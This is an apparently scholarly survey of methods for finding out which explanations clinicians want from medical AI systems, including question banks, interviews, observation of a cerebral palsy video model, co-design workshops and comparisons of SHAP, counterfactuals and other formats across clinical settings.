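
A question bank is a list of things users might want to know about a model, matched to methods that could answer them. *Questioning the AI* (2020) describes how researchers at IBM built the best-known one. They reviewed the existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about the model's data, output and performance. The questions fell into nine categories, such as "why", "why not" and "what if".

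They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products, who recalled 170 questions from users. The categories did not cover 46 of these (27%). The researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product and used the rest to add five new forms of question. The bank was therefore based first on what the methods could do, and its information about users came from designers. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the bank with people using an AI system and had to add 11 more questions.

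Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a four-step procedure: collect questions from users, sort them, match them to methods, then design a screen and revise it. They tried this with a hospital that wanted to predict events such as unplanned admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses, four of them recruited through IBM, first described how they assess risk and what an AI system could do for them. The interviewers then asked what questions the system would have to answer, why they would ask each one and what a good answer would look like.

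They collected 54 questions, between three and twelve from each person. Four categories came out on top:

| Category | Participants who asked | Typical question | What the team decided to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 of 9 | What are this patient's main risk factors? | Feature importance |
| How to be that | 6 of 9 | What can I do to lower the risk? | Features whose change would lower the predicted risk |
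| Data | 5 of 9 | Which conditions did patients in the training data have? | Facts about the training data and its gaps |
| Performance | 4 of 9 | For which patients does it work worse? | The model's confidence in each prediction |

In two rows, the answer doesn't fit the question. A clinician who asks how to lower the risk means the patient's risk, but the bank's category covers what would change the model's prediction. So the first design suggested removing risk factors such as a past emergency visit, which nobody can undo. The team then excluded features that cannot change and linked others to practical help, such as a vaccine order for a patient at risk of pneumonia.

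Similarly, a doctor cannot learn from the confidence level for one prediction which groups of patients the model performs poorly on. The engineers doubted they could describe those groups reliably. Leaving the descriptions out may have been sensible, but it did not answer the clinicians' question.

The team ranked the categories by the number of questions in each. A participant with long experience of AI asked twelve questions, so her interests counted four times as much as those of someone who asked three. Counting the people who asked a question in each category would avoid this.

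### Roundtables

A roundtable gathers many opinions quickly, but it is often hard to tell whose they are. In the recording of the van der Schaar Lab's *Revolutionizing Healthcare* (2021), an online session on interpretability, Mihaela van der Schaar, who also co-wrote Imrie and colleagues' list of five post hoc methods, spoke for about the first 20 minutes. A panel of four clinicians then discussed definitions, types of interpretability, linear models and clinical settings for 40 minutes. More than 40 healthcare professionals attended, but their attendance should not be counted as 40 interviews. For a later session, *Revolutionizing Healthcare #22* (2023), the lab's organizers invited the audience to bring questions, which is closer to a consultation.

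The PHG Foundation, a health policy charity connected with the University of Cambridge, held three roundtables in 2019 for the project that Ordish and Hall worked on. The first had seven participants, mainly developers. The second, in July, had a clinical focus. Its eight participants included a neuroradiologist and a pathology fellow, but also psychologists and a patient group's communications officer. The third had 20 participants, mostly policymakers and regulators. At the first two, participants discussed four imaginary tools, including one that decided who should go to intensive care.

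One of the papers that participants received beforehand was titled *Why explainable learning matters for health*. That is a leading title for a consultation, yet some people at the clinical roundtable still doubted that interpretability was important. They preferred reports of predictive accuracy and of errors on new patients. The developers had found the importance of interpretability less controversial.

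The clinical group broadly agreed that health professionals usually choose tools by official approval, such as a European safety mark or a recommendation from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the English health service. Those who want to know more ask about the training data and the outputs, but not necessarily about the weight of each feature. This seems to contradict the Toronto interviews, in which feature importance was crucial. The difference may arise because the Toronto doctors were imagining an alarm for one patient, while the roundtable also discussed whether to use a tool at all. It may also come from who took part, but readers cannot tell, because the published summary grades each finding as broad agreement, partial agreement or dissent without stating who held which view.

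### Interviews compared with focus groups and surveys

Klünder reports one of the few direct comparisons of these methods. It took place at a German IT consulting company, where staff described what they wanted explained about their personnel management software. Half of the interviewees and one of the two focus groups first answered openly and then went through a list of categories. The other half had the list from the start. Everyone in the survey answered openly first. These are the results from the open stage:

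| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Distinct needs | 19 | 96 | 327 |
| Distinct needs per person | 3.2 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Distinct needs per hour of everyone's time | about 6 | about 13 | about 9 |

Interviews found the most needs per person and per hour, and the survey found the most in total. Focus groups did badly by both measures, perhaps because six people had to share the time. However, only 188 of the 895 people who started the survey gave usable answers.

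Interviewees who saw the categories after the open stage finished with an average of 14.8 needs, compared with 11.7 for those who had them from the start. This supports asking open questions before showing the categories, but with nine people in each group and no statistical test, the difference could be due to chance.

By the end of the sessions that began with open questions, the interviews had produced 133 distinct needs, 105 of which had come up in neither the focus group nor the survey. For a hospital, this small overlap between methods is probably more important than the ranking. A count of needs treats trivial and vital requests as equal, and 12 of the 96 needs from the open interviews concerned missing software features.

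In a survey, clinicians can also judge specific explanations instead of only saying what they want. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, researchers in Pavia had ten doctors judge explanations of predictions about real past patients. They matched the doctors in pairs by experience and had two of them think aloud as they answered. Thinking aloud reveals some of the reasoning behind a rating, but these doctors were reasoning about patients they did not have to treat.

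Klünder's comparison left out observation, so it shows only that interviews did better than two other ways of asking. Watching people work might reveal needs that all three methods missed, especially since Mingels and colleagues suspected that many of their clinicians knew too little about AI to describe their needs fully.

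## Watching clinicians use an early version of the system

Developers can find out what clinicians need by giving them an early working version of the system and watching how they use it. Sporsem and colleagues describe a Norwegian team that did this after direct questions had failed. The team's neural network predicts cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from a three-minute video of a baby.

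### Nine infants and a graph

The hospital, in Trondheim, screens babies who had complications before or during birth. Nine in ten of them do not have cerebral palsy, but specialists usually can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two years old. One clinician described the assessment as a "gut feeling" that comes from watching the child. The network learned from 557 videos that researchers had collected over 17 years.

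Sporsem and colleagues followed the developers and three clinicians for 18 months. They interviewed the developers eight times and sat in on ten of their meetings. One researcher, dressed in scrubs, spent 73 hours observing the clinicians at work.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the network. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups, and found that the questions interrupted their work with real patients. The head of the clinic then allowed a test on up to ten infants, and the developers recruited nine. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on the child's further treatment. The first test version gave no explanations because the developers hoped the clinicians would start asking for them.

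The network predicted a 1% risk for infant 1, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. It also predicted a 1% risk for infant 2, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned to see the child again in three months. A specialist whom the paper calls Hanne asked to see what the model had seen in the video, to find out "if we are thinking alike".

The developers concluded that Hanne wanted to compare judgments and did not need to know how the network worked. They spent three days watching the clinicians make decisions. Once, the three clinicians disagreed about a baby. The one who saw signs of cerebral palsy played the same ten seconds of video three times, pointing at the screen, until the other two agreed, and none of them put into words what they had seen.

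By the time infant 3 arrived, the developers had built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of video. The overall prediction was 8%, and Hanne, who had found no signs of cerebral palsy, wondered why it wasn't 0% or 1%. The graph rose in the last 30 seconds, so she and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself. The clinicians kept using the graph this way for the other infants.

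The network and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about infant 8. The network predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and scored the baby's movements with a standard assessment, on which the baby did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

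The developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps. They themselves wanted to know which patterns the network used, and one admitted that they had assumed the clinicians wanted the same.

### Evaluative requirements

The graph met what Sporsem and colleagues call an evaluative requirement. Such a requirement specifies what evidence a system must show, and what users must be able to do with that evidence, so that they can test and revise their own hypotheses against the system's output. In Trondheim, the requirement might be that clinicians must be able to find and replay the stretches of video with the highest predicted risk.

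The term comes from Miller's (2023) proposal for Evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Miller imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision-support software, like Bluster, recommends an answer and explains why it is right, so a doctor who disagrees gets little help in examining any other answer. Miller argues that software should behave more like Prudence, because experts usually think of a few likely answers and then look for evidence about each.

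For a suspicious mole, such software might rule out the unlikely diagnoses and list the evidence for and against each of the others. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin cancer. The tool uses a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how common a finding is with and without the suspected disease. If 60% of melanomas and 15% of other moles had an irregular border (invented figures), an irregular border would be four times as common in melanoma and would count as evidence for it.

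At one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That isn't strong evidence, since people may like the idea of Prudence more than the extra work it requires. Experiments on whether the approach improves decisions have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, report higher accuracy and less reliance on the software, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that decisions were slower and no better. Miller recommends the approach only for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. That description covers screening for cerebral palsy but not a nurse's one-minute decision about a night-time alert.

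The Trondheim graph is only partly an example of Evaluative AI. The network gives a single answer, as Bluster would, and the graph contains no evidence for or against other explanations of the baby's movements. The order of events may have mattered as much as the graph. The clinicians always made up their own minds before they saw the prediction, and Miller cites experiments in which this order slightly reduced over-reliance. If the software had shown the 76% first, the clinicians might have searched the video only for signs that confirmed it.

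The graph shows when the predicted risk was high, but not why. The clinicians inferred that the clenched fist was the reason. The network might have responded instead to a leg movement in the same few seconds, or to a shaking camera. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians believe that the system reasons as they do and then give its predictions too much weight. When Hanne asked what she had missed, she could have been carefully reconsidering her judgment or starting to rely too much on the system.

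### Limits of the cerebral palsy study

The study cannot show whether the graph made anyone's judgment more accurate. Sporsem and colleagues do not report whether infant 8 turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it is unclear whether the closer watch was justified. Even with full follow-up, nine infants would have been too few. If one screened infant in ten has the condition, a group of nine will contain no cases about 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

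Three clinicians in one clinic may not be typical. They used the graph and said they liked it, but they never had to choose a treatment while looking at the system's prediction. The hospital and the university may profit if the system reaches the market. Two of the paper's authors were also informants in the study, but they took no part in collecting or analysing the data, which reduces the risk of bias.

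The failure of direct questions is weaker evidence against interviews than it looks, because most of the developers were data scientists with little training in interviewing, and the clinicians knew little about AI. In Toronto, Tonekaboni and colleagues got detailed answers from doctors who already knew about machine learning and had a specific alarm to discuss. Hanne, too, eventually said what she wanted, once she had a real case in which the prediction did not match the baby's condition. This suggests that developers should keep asking, but during or just after a real case.

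But observing clinicians this way required a trained network, permission to test it on infants and many days in the clinic. Most projects can't do that for every design decision, so researchers have tried less demanding ways to give clinicians something concrete to react to.

### Designing with clinicians

In co-design, the future users help to make design decisions instead of only commenting on them. Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*, worked with 15 gynaecologists in the Netherlands and the UK. Their example was an existing network that outlines ovarian cancer on CT scans. Ten of the gynaecologists attended a workshop:

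1. The researchers took 28 recommendations for explaining AI from published reviews and printed each on a card.
2. Four small teams sorted the cards into groups and chose their own names for them.
3. Everyone arranged the groups on a wall, according to how important the information was and when clinicians should receive it. They could add or remove groups.

Six gynaecologists, one of whom had attended the workshop, then criticized the resulting map in individual interviews. They also invented typical colleagues, such as a quiet and thorough one, and placed each next to the information that colleague would care about most.

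The gynaecologists considered the reasons for using the tool more important than an explanation of how it works, and they wanted to know those reasons before the hospital introduced it. They also added a group that matched none of the cards, about whether the tool had proved its value and what happened to patients. A questionnaire based on the 28 recommendations would not have covered that group.

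Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Two of the four teams put the card "Personalise explanations" among the less relevant ones, yet the finished map has a place for personalizing the tool's use and output. The interviewees started from a copy of the workshop's map, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence. The participants saw only slides about the network. They could say what would persuade them to adopt such a tool, but without using it they could not discover what they would want to know halfway through a difficult scan.

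Another approach is to build a reusable collection of designs. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, started with 20 kinds of information from the medical literature, such as the evidence against a diagnosis or the system's record on similar patients. Six Dutch paediatricians read about a fictional seven-year-old who showed signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They rated how important each kind of information would be if a system agreed with their diagnosis, and again if it found nothing wrong.

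The researchers then turned all 20 into 12 design patterns. Each pattern states a problem in the form "the user needs to know X", shows an example screen and usually gives the reasons for the design. The pattern for certainty, for instance, uses five plain-language levels instead of a percentage. The researchers had found that people could mistake 50% for a random guess, even when it was the highest figure among several possible diagnoses.

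The same six paediatricians gave the 12 screens mostly high ratings, so the ratings are a poor guide to what to leave out. In the first round, each of the 20 kinds of information had received the top score from at least one paediatrician, so the researchers dropped nothing.

The paediatricians also rated what they would include when explaining their own diagnosis to a colleague or a parent. Not all of them thought it important to mention evidence against their diagnosis, but all of them wanted that kind of evidence from the software. This fits Miller's view that doctors want help criticizing an answer. The paediatricians expected to need less explanation as they got used to the system, but a study of an invented patient cannot test whether they would.

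### Varying what the screen shows

A clinician's reaction to one screen does not show what they would have done with a different screen, or with none. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving different doctors different information about the same patients.

The researchers first joined the morning rounds of six intensive care teams and asked about their hardest decisions. The teams said they needed little help with the first steps in treating sepsis, which guidelines largely settle, and differed most over later choices, such as how much fluid to give. So the researchers chose four complicated sepsis patients from hospital records and built seven screens from a model that finds the 100 most similar past patients. Some screens showed a risk score or the patient's unusual features, some showed what other doctors had done, and one simply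 recommended a treatment.

Twenty-five doctors training in intensive care then thought aloud as they decided how to treat the four patients. Each doctor saw a different screen for each of three patients and no AI information for the fourth.

One patient, given the pseudonym Richard Sullivan, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Every screen for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw no screen. The mention alone could prompt doctors to consider diuretics, regardless of what the screen showed about how well the drugs worked. Doctors often insisted that a screen had not influenced them, so comparing groups is a useful check on what they say.

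However, the groups were small. If the screens had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time, and the researchers looked at many possible effects. No one knows whether diuretics were the better choice, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not try to measure whether any screen improved decisions.

The researchers sorted the reactions into eleven patterns, such as second-guessing a plan after learning that few other doctors had chosen it. A list of the features that a patient shared with similar patients, which resembles an ordinary feature-based explanation, did not visibly influence any of the doctors. But a list of one patient's unusual features drew attention to her history of heart valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the list looked for further evidence, decided that the problem had passed and concluded that she could tolerate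 more fluid. Designers who want doctors to reconsider a first impression could start from results like these.

### Letting an algorithm choose the explanation

Software can also do part of the comparison. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar trained a neural network to predict whether a patient with heart failure would die within a year. A separate program then showed doctors different combinations of evidence about the network, including its accuracy, its training data and simpler models that imitate it. This program used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The reward was the doctor's confidence in the network, on a scale from 1 to 5.

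The program has to balance showing the combination with the best ratings so far against trying others that might be better. It used a standard rule called UCB1, which picks the combination with the highest value of

average rating + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of ratings so far, *n*ⱼ is the number for combination *j*, and ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second term is a bonus for combinations with few ratings.

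Fourteen doctors took part, and 30 computer scientists guessed how confident an average doctor would be. For general information about the network, the computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except how the researchers had trained it. The doctors rated four other combinations higher, and they were less confident after seeing everything than after seeing some of the shorter combinations. For individual patients, a tool for changing the patient's details and watching the risk change seemed to raise doctors' confidence a lot. Learning whether the patient had actually survived raised it only slightly, though the computer scientists had predicted the reverse.

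None of these differences was statistically significant. There were eight combinations of general evidence, so if each doctor rated one, each combination got fewer than two ratings on average. After 14 ratings, a combination rated twice has a bonus of 1.62, which is more than the whole range of the rating scale. At that stage the program is still mostly trying out combinations and has learned very little about which ones doctors prefer.

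More doctors would solve that problem, but an algorithm can only choose among options that someone has built. This program could not have produced the five-second graph, however much data it had. The Trondheim developers thought of the graph after watching clinicians replay a video.

### Whether confidence is the right target

Lahav and colleagues argue that a model nobody trusts is useless, however well people understand it. That is true, but their reward does not depend on whether the network is right. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for a points score that doctors already use. A doctor should trust such a network somewhat, but not completely.

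An invented example shows how maximizing confidence can go wrong. A model is right about 75 of 100 patients, and doctors see its predictions on one of two screens:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (of 75) | 72 | 66 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 25) | 22 | 8 |
| All predictions accepted | 94 | 74 |
| Correct predictions accepted plus wrong ones rejected | 75 | 83 |

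A program that rewards acceptance would choose screen A, although doctors using screen B respond correctly to more patients. The same problem may be hidden in real ratings. Of the items in the heart failure study, only the one showing whether the patient survived lets a doctor check whether a particular prediction was right, and it seems to have affected confidence less than the interactive tool did.

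A better reward would give a point for accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one. Researchers can calculate it from past patients' records, where the outcomes are already known. They would still have to decide whether the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, since missing a cardiac arrest usually does more harm than checking on a healthy patient.

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured what people can do instead of how they feel. They also used the measurements to choose the model itself, rather than an explanation of it. They trained hundreds of decision trees and kept those above a set accuracy. People then did forward simulation, working out a tree's prediction for a given case. A tree's score was the average of

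longest time allowed − average time taken

so faster answers meant a higher score. Testing every tree would take too long, so after each round a statistical model estimated which untested tree was likely to do well, and people tried that one next.

After ten rounds, people were answering faster on both datasets. The winning tree for one dataset had the fewest branching points and the shortest paths, while the winner for the other used the fewest features. A developer who had picked one of these stand-in measures in advance would probably have chosen the wrong tree for one dataset. Simulations led to the similar conclusion that measuring the right quantity roughly on a few cases can be better than measuring the wrong one exactly.

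Only seven to nine machine learning researchers took part per dataset, and the differences were not statistically significant. An earlier attempt with paid online workers failed because their times varied too much to show a difference between two trees. Lage and colleagues concluded that such tests should use the people who will work with the model.

The method also doesn't reward accuracy above the threshold. One task was to identify poisonous mushrooms, which some trees did perfectly, but the researchers set the threshold at 95%. The method could therefore select a quick tree that gets one mushroom in twenty wrong over a perfect one. A hospital would need to set its threshold much more carefully.

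Speed is not the right target for every user either, because people who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes, as in the apartment experiments. Lage and colleagues point out that their procedure works with any task, including spotting errors, so a hospital could use it to count the wrong alerts that nurses catch. The hospital would need more nurses or more questions, because it could measure response time on every case but error-spotting only on the cases that the model gets wrong.

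## Which explanations clinicians ask for, by clinical setting

Hospital clinicians use explanations mainly to check a model's output, according to *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a May 2026 review of 16 interview and focus-group studies by van Dort and colleagues. In nine of the studies, clinicians wanted explanations so they could check the output, and in eight they wanted information they could act on. In four, clinicians had trouble reading SHAP plots or values.

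The review excluded studies that only asked clinicians what they wanted before a system existed, so these clinicians had at least seen an early version. Only five of the studies examined a system that was in use or close to it. The number of studies that mention a need is a poor measure of how many clinicians share it.

Clinical settings differ mostly in how much time clinicians have and what they can do with an explanation. An emergency doctor may have a few seconds for one, while a GP may need one to discuss with the patient.

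### The main reasons for a prediction

Clinicians in most settings want to know which findings drove a prediction, especially when it surprises them. In one reviewed study, dietitians looked at the factors behind a malnutrition score when they doubted it. In another, kidney specialists who couldn't follow the reasons relied on their own assessment. A junior doctor wanted to know only which factors and values to look at, not how the algorithm worked.

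Checking explanations against what clinicians already know favours reasons they already believe. When an unfamiliar biomarker appeared in a system's explanation for brain haemorrhage patients, one clinician wondered whether it was nonsense or something medicine had missed. Clinicians used the explanations to confirm what they knew, although the developers had hoped the explanations would reveal new knowledge.

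Clinicians ask for explanations least in emergencies. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not mind how an algorithm reached its answer as long as the algorithm was highly accurate. They said emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn the algorithm's weaknesses.

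Clinicians who work with images often mainly need to know where to look. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, which offers specialist opinion rather than survey evidence, argues that a doctor performing an endoscopy may need to know where a lesion is, while a pathologist may need tissue features that can be traced on the slide. In a Canadian study from the review, seven doctors tried a tool that rated the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays and could overlay a heat map. They liked switching the map on and off to check which parts of the lung the tool had picked out. But they couldn't tell how those areas affected the severity score, which is Rudin's objection to heat maps. Some also wrongly assumed that the score included the vital signs displayed beside it.

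GPs have more time and often need a different kind of explanation. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about clinical decisions for patients with several long-term conditions, nine of the 20 professionals said a stated rationale would give them more confidence, especially in unfamiliar advice. For example, when choosing an antidepressant for a patient who takes aspirin, a GP wanted to see the risk of bleeding weighed against the risks of weight gain and higher blood pressure, which a list of the model's inputs would not show.

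There is little evidence that junior staff need more explanation than senior staff, though researchers often conclude that they do. In the Australian intensive care interviews by Rahman and colleagues, only two of the 14 participants linked experience to the need for explanation, and the one quoted was a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues.

### How sure the model is

Six of the 14 Australian participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar concern among eight epilepsy doctors. They rated some of the explanations as clear and plausible, but most would not have used them to explain a case to a colleague. One reason they gave was that nobody had told them how reliable the predictions and explanations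 were.

A risk score alone does not show how uncertain the estimate is. If a tool reports a 30% risk of a complication because 3 of 10 comparable patients had one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If 300 of 1,000 patients had one, the interval runs from about 27% to 33%. The screen shows 30% in both cases, but a doctor might reasonably ignore the estimate based on 10 patients and act on the one based on 1,000.

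A model's confidence can also mislead. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops that the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator held with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. Participants saw a neural network's predictions of heart attack risk for two artificial patients. Both predictions had 97% confidence, but one wrongly placed a patient in the high-risk group. The reasons LIME gave for the wrong prediction made clinical sense: the patient was over 75, with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a past stroke. A doctor who checked both the confidence and the reasons would have found nothing suspicious.

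Clinicians in the review also preferred whole-number percentages, and one heart specialist objected that a figure such as 58.6% implies a precision that the evidence may not support. For urgent alarms, a hospital could use the model's certainty to decide which alerts to show, as some of the Toronto clinicians suggested to Tonekaboni and colleagues. Staff would then not have to read a confidence interval, but this would also hide some correct alerts.

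### Change over time

In intensive care, the direction of a measurement can matter as much as its value. Ten of the 14 participants in the Australian interviews wanted explanations to show information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, instead of isolated routine facts. A senior nurse said everyone knows a long hospital stay raises a patient's risk, so naming it as a reason adds little. Staff in a children's intensive care unit wanted explanations to show that oxygen was falling or creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) was rising. An ordinary SHAP value such as "pulse: +24" does not show whether the pulse is going up or down.

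Outpatient clinicians also follow trends, but over months. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care providers a mock-up that plotted the amount of virus in a patient's blood across clinic visits. The mock-up numbered the visits instead of dating them, and the researchers suspect this lowered its ratings for transparency. Without dates, a clinician cannot tell whether a rise took two weeks or a year. A tool that reads a single X-ray, with no earlier one for comparison, may not need dates.

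### Similar patients

Explanations based on similar patients get the most mixed reactions. The Toronto clinicians did not want them for urgent work, but lack of time is only part of the problem. Most of the ten cancer specialists in a Spanish study from the review found them confusing even for predicting whether lung cancer would return, which is rarely urgent. They felt that the system had just fetched similar records without showing how it had analysed them.

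Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinicians, mostly nurses, about four kinds of explanation for predictions of death in hospital. Showing similar patients was the least popular kind for use in practice, yet more participants said it increased their trust than said the same about highlighting words. They may have valued past cases as evidence that a prediction was reasonable but not wanted to read three admission notes during a shift.

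Clinicians seem to welcome past cases most where medicine has little other evidence. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one doctor found it useful to know what other doctors had done "because there's no study on that".

### Training data and known limits

Clinicians mostly want to learn about the training data before they start using a system. In the British workshops, they asked for a short briefing on the data and the clinical knowledge behind the model, and had little interest in its technical workings. Mingels and colleagues heard a similar request for a brief summary with more detail available. The training population is the same for every alert, so describing it each time would waste space.

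Some of a model's limits depend on the patient, so a briefing cannot cover them. The malnutrition score in the review was calculated at fixed times of day, sometimes before key results were available. Clinicians using another system said that hospital records were often out of date, and clinicians in four studies worried about unusual patients. A warning that today's blood results are missing therefore belongs next to the score.

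Clinicians may also trust a system for one purpose but not another. A senior intensive care doctor told Rahman and colleagues that he or she would trust the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or dose.

### What to do next

Many clinicians want explanations they can act on. One clinician in the review complained that a history of high blood pressure is not a useful reason for a prediction because nobody can change it, and asked for factors that treatment can alter.

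Van Dort and colleagues note that clinicians often used the listed factors to decide what to treat, although most of the models and explanations were not designed for that. Treating a factor may lower the model's score without helping the patient. Developers who want to recommend a treatment therefore need evidence about its effects, which feature attributions do not provide.

Counterfactuals seem well suited to this need. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart professionals about a planned system for monitoring heart failure patients at home. The professionals valued counterfactuals as a guide to action, but the researchers warn that the software must restrict which changes it proposes. In the British workshops, software without such restrictions proposed moving one patient into the low-risk group by removing angina, diabetes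 and erectile dysfunction and making the patient younger.

In HIV care, the step that would help a patient may not involve any of the model's inputs. Based on early conversations with clinicians, Wu and colleagues built their mock-up around viral measurements. When clinicians used it, they stressed that patients' social circumstances were central to their own judgments of risk. The participants included social workers and case managers, who cannot change a prescription but may be able to help with those circumstances.

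Clinicians welcome suggestions less when they already know what to do. In the sepsis study, irrelevant or unrealistic options frustrated doctors, and for straightforward decisions they valued AI only if it reinforced the guidelines they already trusted.

### Direct comparisons of formats

A few studies asked clinicians to compare explanation formats for the same predictions. They include the studies by Hou and Wang, Liedeker and colleagues, and Haas and colleagues, and the Pavia study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which used predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed.

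| Study | Formats compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and Wang | Written reasons; words highlighted by LIME; words highlighted by attention weights; similar patients | 15 of 32 ranked written reasons first and 12 ranked LIME first |
| *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* | SHAP; a small decision tree; a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) | SHAP preferred overall, but less clearly by emergency doctors |
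| Liedeker and colleagues | Sentences giving reasons for a diagnosis, counterfactuals, or reasons to exclude the alternatives | Reasons for the diagnosis rated best |
| Haas and colleagues | SHAP; counterfactuals; Anchors (short rules that nearly always fix the prediction) | SHAP widely preferred, Anchors too superficial |

Written reasons did well in Hou and Wang's survey, but this result is hard to interpret because the reasons did not come from the model that made the prediction. The researchers gave the patient's admission note and the predicted outcome to a separate language model, GPT-4, and asked for three reasons for the prediction and three against. In Miller's terms, these reasons justify the prediction rather than describe what the predicting model computed. The researchers also checked that the examples in the survey contained no obvious errors, so participants did not see the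 method's worst output.

The attention highlights came from the predicting model itself, but no participant ranked them first. Twenty-one participants complained about irrelevant highlights, such as "of" and "with". This result shows how easily plausible explanations can do well in a preference survey, whether or not they are faithful. Participants were not choosing between a faithful explanation and an attractive one, though, because attention weights are themselves an unreliable guide to what mattered in the prediction.

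Liedeker and colleagues similarly edited their explanations, which were meant to help doctors distinguish epileptic seizures from fainting and from seizures with psychological causes. Each reason for a diagnosis used the two most important features according to LIME. If medical experts had not listed those features as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less important ones that the experts had listed. This probably made the explanations more plausible but less faithful to the model.

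The same doctors wrote their own explanations before seeing the software's. They most often called a case typical of its diagnosis, and next most often excluded the alternatives. Yet they rated the software's attempts at exclusion low, perhaps because two features are too few to exclude a disease convincingly. They also disliked seeing the same pattern of explanation for every case, because they expected a difficult case to need a fuller explanation than an easy one.

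Preferences also varied with specialty. In Pavia, infectious disease doctors chose SHAP in 72% of their judgments. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor, thinking aloud, said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. But that doctor and an infectious disease colleague each spent an average of more than 30 seconds on each tree and 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation, so a format that feels natural can still take longer to read. The percentages come from only five doctors per specialty, who made ten judgments each.

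SHAP's popularity in these comparisons seems to conflict with the complaints in the review, but the type of plot may partly explain the difference. One complaint was about "too many dots", which suggests a plot of many patients at once, whereas a bar chart for one patient is much simpler. The Pavia doctors had also watched a training video on how to read each format. And a clinician can prefer SHAP to two alternatives while finding all three hard to use.

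Combining formats is an obvious compromise. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a survey about risks in pregnancy, 14 clinicians in Bangladesh preferred a combined explanation to single methods in 30 of 42 responses. The responses are not independent, because each clinician gave three. All had less than five years' experience, and a clinician with a full schedule might have less patience for the extra material. Haas and colleagues recommend a quick overview with optional detail, which fits the requests for short, optional explanations in the Australian interviews.

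### When two methods give different reasons

Rahman and colleagues showed participants two patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted. For the first, one explanation method put the vital sign that set off the hospital's alarm at the top of its list, while the other left it out of its top three. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

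Twelve of the 14 participants said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and should be weighed with everything else they knew. Three said that different evidence can lead to the same decision. But three others warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and one senior doctor said that information out of context might leave them less certain.

The participants' general lack of concern about the disagreement makes sense if every alert sends someone to the bedside, because the nurse will check all the vital signs anyway. It would be harder to justify if doctors chose the treatment based on the reason given for the alert. If one method attributed the alert to low blood pressure and the other to breathing, a doctor who acted on the first might give fluids that made the breathing worse.

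Seven participants wanted explanations that fitted their own way of thinking, and one preferred a method because it matched what the participant already believed about the patient. Such agreement is a reasonable basis for choosing a useful prompt, but it is poor evidence of what the model did. A match with the hospital's alarm does not settle that either, because the model predicts hours in advance and may have relied on something other than the vital sign that eventually crossed the threshold.

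### Different questions from different groups

Clinicians are only one of the five groups whose questions Imrie and colleagues match to kinds of post hoc explanation. This is a selection:

| Group | Typical questions | Kinds of explanation suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Do the features the model uses make sense? | Feature-based, concept-based |
| Medical researchers | How are the features related to each other? | Feature-based, model-based, counterfactual |
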